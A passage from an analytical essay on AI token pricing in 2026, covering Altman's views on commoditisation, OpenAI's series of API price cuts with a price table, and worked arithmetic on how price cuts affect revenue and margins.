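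Altman also used TSMC as an example in Washington, when talking about competition with China. He expected the basic science of AI to become common knowledge, simple enough to fit on a T-shirt, as happened with the transistor. But TSMC can still make things nobody else can, because it knows how to run the process. He thought AI companies would likewise keep an advantage in their operations, their training data, how usable their models are, and how well they fit into customers' work. He suggested the biggest difference might be "who has the infrastructure and how much of it".

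Fitting into customers' work is probably the strongest item on the list after infrastructure. A company that has connected an agent to its documents, permissions and accounting system can't replace it as easily as a programmer changes a setting. The software around the model also matters. Friar reports that the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on a public set of reasoning puzzles, using a sixth of the output tokens, after OpenAI improved how the surrounding system managed the model's earlier reasoning. A competitor with an equally good model would still need to build the integrations and surrounding software.

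Infrastructure can be profitable even if Evans is right that tokens become a commodity. If every provider sells a million output tokens for $10, one that makes them for $5 earns five times as much on each sale as one that makes them for $9. OpenAI has designed its own inference chip, which Altman said was aimed at the cheapest inference rather than the fastest. He expected to have the first chips running at scale by the end of 2026.

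However, Altman seems to accept much of the commodity argument. In *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), which probably took place on 29 April and which the payments company Stripe published on 19 May, he said he would be happy for OpenAI to be a "forever low margin" business as long as it was huge and growing fast. He wanted OpenAI to supply an "intelligence meter" that other companies could build on. He also doubted that anyone would have huge margins in AI, because customers can switch by asking an agent to move everything to the new provider, and switching gets easier as AI improves. Easy switching counts against his own point about workflows.

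A provider with a low margin can still make a large profit. A 5% margin on $1 trillion of revenue yields $50 billion, more than the $20 billion from a 50% margin on $40 billion. But low margins make training much harder to pay for. A provider needs $13.3 billion of revenue to cover a $6 billion training bill at a 45% gross margin, and $60 billion at a 10% margin.

A token seller also needs steady demand, because it must commit to paying for compute years ahead. Anthropic's commitments total roughly $800 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Kahn warns that these commitments could put great pressure on the company's margins if demand slows. A provider with high margins could survive a bad year under such contracts more easily than the business Altman described to Collison.

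### The price cuts of 2026

The first reports of a price war came in June. *OpenAI considers drastic price cuts, anticipating war for users with Anthropic* (Christy, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal story that OpenAI might sharply lower its token prices. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) added that OpenAI was considering cuts if Anthropic made them too, but had not yet decided. The cuts began seven weeks later.

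The table lists the main price changes, in dollars per million input and output tokens. Most of the dates and prices come from Woolf's timeline and OpenAI's announcements.

| Date | Model | Before | After | Same model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 | Yes |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 | Yes |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 | Yes, for three months |
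| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $2 / $10 | No |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.10 / $0.50 | No |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 | No |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | $2 / $12 | $1 / $5 | No |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 | No |

The last column matters because releasing a new model at a lower price differs from cutting the price of an existing one. Yicai's headline says that OpenAI halved the price of its new model in October. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* confirms that the standard API price is 50% lower than GPT-5.6 Terra's, but customers had to change models to get it. Compared with the July price in the table, the output price fell by slightly more than half. Most customers would presumably want to switch, since OpenAI reports that the new Terra performs better than the old one. On one test of professional computer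 work, it matched GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship, at a tenth of the price per token.

OpenAI attributes the July cuts to efficiency. Its engineers, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, had lowered the cost of serving the model by 20% and made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Together, those gains would reduce costs by about 30%, far less than 80%. OpenAI mentions other improvements without giving figures, so efficiency may explain more of the cuts. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reports a similar explanation for September's lower prices.

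Competition very likely explains much of the rest. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) and Reuters' *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* (2026) both mention pressure from cheaper Chinese models. In April, DeepSeek released V4 Flash, a small open-weight model, at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output. When GPT-5.6 Luna came out, its output cost more than 21 times as much. By late September, the new Luna's output cost less than twice DeepSeek's April price, and its input was cheaper. Woolf also points out that without the July cut, Luna would have done worse than another DeepSeek model on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task.

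The pattern fits Evans's argument well for small and middle models. It fits less well at the top, where a large model still cost $10 and $50 through October and the November cut was only 20%. But a model doesn't stay at the top for long. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best new model in April, cost $5 and $30. By the end of September, GPT-6.1 Sol was better and cost $2 and $10.

### What a 50% price cut does to revenue

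Altman told Collison that demand for AI rises more than proportionally as the price falls, and that at a low enough price it is "effectively uncapped". If he is right, a provider can increase its revenue by cutting prices. After a 50% cut, a provider has to sell twice as many tokens to bring in the same revenue as before.

Suppose it sells 1 billion output tokens at $10 per million and earns $10,000. It then cuts the price to $5.

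| Tokens sold after the cut | Revenue | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | $7,500 | Down 25% |
| 2 billion | $10,000 | None |
| 3 billion | $15,000 | Up 50% |

Use has to more than double for revenue to rise. For Luna's 80% cut, it had to grow more than fivefold.

The price cut reduces profit more sharply than revenue. If a million tokens cost $4 to produce, the provider's gross profit on them falls from $6 to $1, so it has to sell six times as many tokens to make the same gross profit. If it also halves its production costs to $2, it only has to sell twice as many. Efficiency therefore matters a lot to a provider that wants to flood the market with tokens.

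Some evidence that use can grow this fast comes from Vercel, which routes developers' requests to many companies' models. Data reproduced by Woolf show that by October the average cost of a token there had fallen to 43.3% of its April level, but total spending had risen, so customers must have been using more than 2.3 times as many tokens. Lower prices don't explain all of that growth, because the models had also improved and developers were handing more work to agents.

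Demand doesn't always respond like that, as MBI Deep Dives shows with Illumina, which makes machines for reading DNA. The cost of sequencing kept falling, and Illumina's customers sequenced much more DNA, but not enough to make up for the lower prices. MBI Deep Dives expects Illumina's 2026 revenue to be about the same as in 2021.

A model provider also needs the capacity to serve the extra demand. If OpenAI's chips are already fully used when it halves a price, it can't sell twice as many tokens. Its revenue from that model will fall unless it builds more data centers, gets more tokens out of the chips it has, or takes capacity from other users, such as ChatGPT's free users.
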